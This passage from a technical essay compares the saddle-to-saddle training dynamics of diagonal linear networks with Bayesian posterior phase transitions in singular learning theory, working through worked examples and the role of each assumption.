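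Three substitutions made this possible. The time average replaces the run's current position, the most probable weights replace the posterior mass, and a Gaussian prior replaces the one with exact zeros. The second substitution loses the most, because the most probable weights change continuously with $n$ here, so there are no phases to switch between. These weights also depend on the coordinates used to write the density, so the prior has to be on the same weights that the optimizer trains.

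Berthier's condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with four features and three data points. When it fails, a second theorem bounds the gap between the average and the lasso optimum. The relative gap stayed below 0.04 in the examples Berthier plots.

### What each assumption contributes

Uncorrelated features are sufficient for the order result but not necessary. In the three-feature example, let the third input have correlation $\rho$ with the others. If $0\le\rho<0.5$, its total is still only $2\rho<1$ when feature 2 enters, so the run adds feature 1, then feature 2, and stops. The posterior does the same. More generally, if the nonzero coefficients have different sizes, small enough correlations can't change either sequence, because there are only finitely many active sets. Pesme and Flammarion give explicit conditions for the training sequence. If the features are nearly orthogonal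 and the gaps between coefficients are large enough, each feature enters at a time close to $1/|\beta^*_i|$.

Separability alone isn't enough in other models. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* proves that such networks learn stronger modes first when their starting weights are small. Suppose a prior gives positive probability to each exact rank of a $4\times4$ matrix. The learning coefficient at rank $r$ is then half the number of free parameters, $r(8-r)$. For ranks 0 to 4 the coefficients are 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8, so each new mode raises the coefficient by less than the one before.

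With strengths 0.1, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04, the last mode reduces the loss more per unit of $\lambda$ than any other. With noise of variance 1 and only the leading terms of the free energy, the posterior goes from rank 0 to rank 1 and then directly to rank 4. Existence holds at every training step because $\lambda$ always rises, but order fails because it requires the gain per unit of $\lambda$ to decline from each mode to the next. In the regression model, uncorrelated features meet this requirement because each adds exactly 1/2 to $\lambda$.

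The earlier rescaling of weights showed that a fixed metric is necessary in some form. Even when inputs are uncorrelated, unequal variances can make training and the posterior add features in opposite orders. A feature with variance 1 and coefficient 1 enters training at $t=1$, while one with variance 4 and coefficient 0.4 enters earlier, at $1/(4\times0.4)=0.625$. The posterior adds the feature with variance 1 first because it reduces the loss by 0.5, compared with 0.32 for the other. The transitions still exist, because both steps add a feature.

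Fixing the metric still leaves the starting weights free. Pesme and Flammarion note that if the weight $u_i$ starts at $\alpha^{k_i}$, the exponents reweight the totals in the algorithm. For uncorrelated features, the entry time becomes $k_i/|\beta^*_i|$. With coefficients 1 and 0.5 and exponents 3 and 1, the entry times are 3 and 2, so training learns the weaker feature first. The starting weights all go to zero whether or not the exponents are equal, and the posterior is the same.

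Vanishing initialization is mostly a convenience. It turns plateaus into exact stops, so one can identify the saddles a run visits without choosing a tolerance. However, the theorem gives no rate of convergence. Pesme and Flammarion report that the match with the limit quickly gets worse after each saddle, and their main illustration uses $\alpha=10^{-120}$ with only seven features.

Starting away from zero changes the path but need not remove the stages. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) follows saddle-to-saddle paths from pretrained weights. In one experiment, the test loss was lowest at saddle 33, then rose sharply as training activated more coordinates. On a fixed, noisy dataset of $N$ samples, such late stages are a problem for the conjecture. Fitting noise with one extra feature typically raises the log-likelihood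 by about half a unit, while the penalty is $\tfrac12\log N$. The stage that activates a typical spurious feature therefore has no matching posterior phase at any sample size up to $N$. It has one only if $n$ is treated as an inverse temperature and keeps increasing past $N$.

Even stating the existence version for plateaus requires an invariant at saddles. The prior with exact zeros provides one by removing the directions in which the loss falls. The two-sided exponent that Levine suggests keeps those directions, and for two-layer networks it has the same value at every saddle. Measuring complexity by the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients might repair the three-feature example, because the norm rises at every step, from 0 to 1.14, 1.34 and 1.9, including the step at which $\lambda$ stays the same. But the norm depends on the units of the inputs, and Watanabe's theorem doesn't apply to it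 because it isn't an exponent of volume.

Gradient flow can move from one phase to another only if a descent path connects them. Diagonal networks always have a descent path, since all their local minima are global. The three-feature example meets this condition and still fails, because a descent path from one phase to the next doesn't make the posterior's leading phases follow the same sequence.

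Considering a distribution over runs helps only if something else spreads the runs to match the posterior. In the small-initialization limit, starting $u$ at $\alpha$ times any fixed vector with no zero entries leads to the same sequence of saddles, so random starts of this kind all pass through $\{1,3\}$ together. With constant noise and slow enough annealing, the distribution follows the posterior phases, but the waiting times are impractically long.

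### Real networks

Some of these assumptions extend beyond two-layer diagonal networks. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) shows that a single algorithm describes both deep diagonal networks and general two-layer ones, with a modified $\ell_1$ norm at the end. In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) replace gradient flow with gradient descent, including its stochastic form. They characterize the solution that training reaches, but not the saddles along the way, and show that the effect of the step size vanishes as the steps get smaller.

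Separable features seem the least plausible assumption. Levine points out that features in a network's activations co-occur, which violates the conditions of the classical theorems on recovering sparse signals. The mechanism in the three-feature example only requires one input to be a fair substitute for several useful ones, as a common word might be for several grammatical cues. The joint escape that Rawal and DeWeese found for nonlinear features is another obstacle.

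Small starting weights are a more realistic assumption, although not at the scales these theorems use. Even with this assumption, deep nonlinear networks lack a proof that covers a whole training run, as Kumar and Haupt note. For transformers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that how these dynamics relate to the specialization of attention heads is not yet fully established. It also says that a sharp change in test loss doesn't imply an abrupt change in any single component, so it can be unclear what the phases before and after a drop should be.

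The existence version has much weaker assumptions than the other two. It requires only that $\lambda$ rises by enough, relative to the constants, whenever the loss falls, and it doesn't need separable features or a particular clock. A theorem for networks that only add structure and never replace it is therefore a reasonable goal. Measurements already suggest that its hypothesis would fail in the regression transformers that switched from a general solution to memorization, and in the training stages where the estimated $\lambda$ fell.
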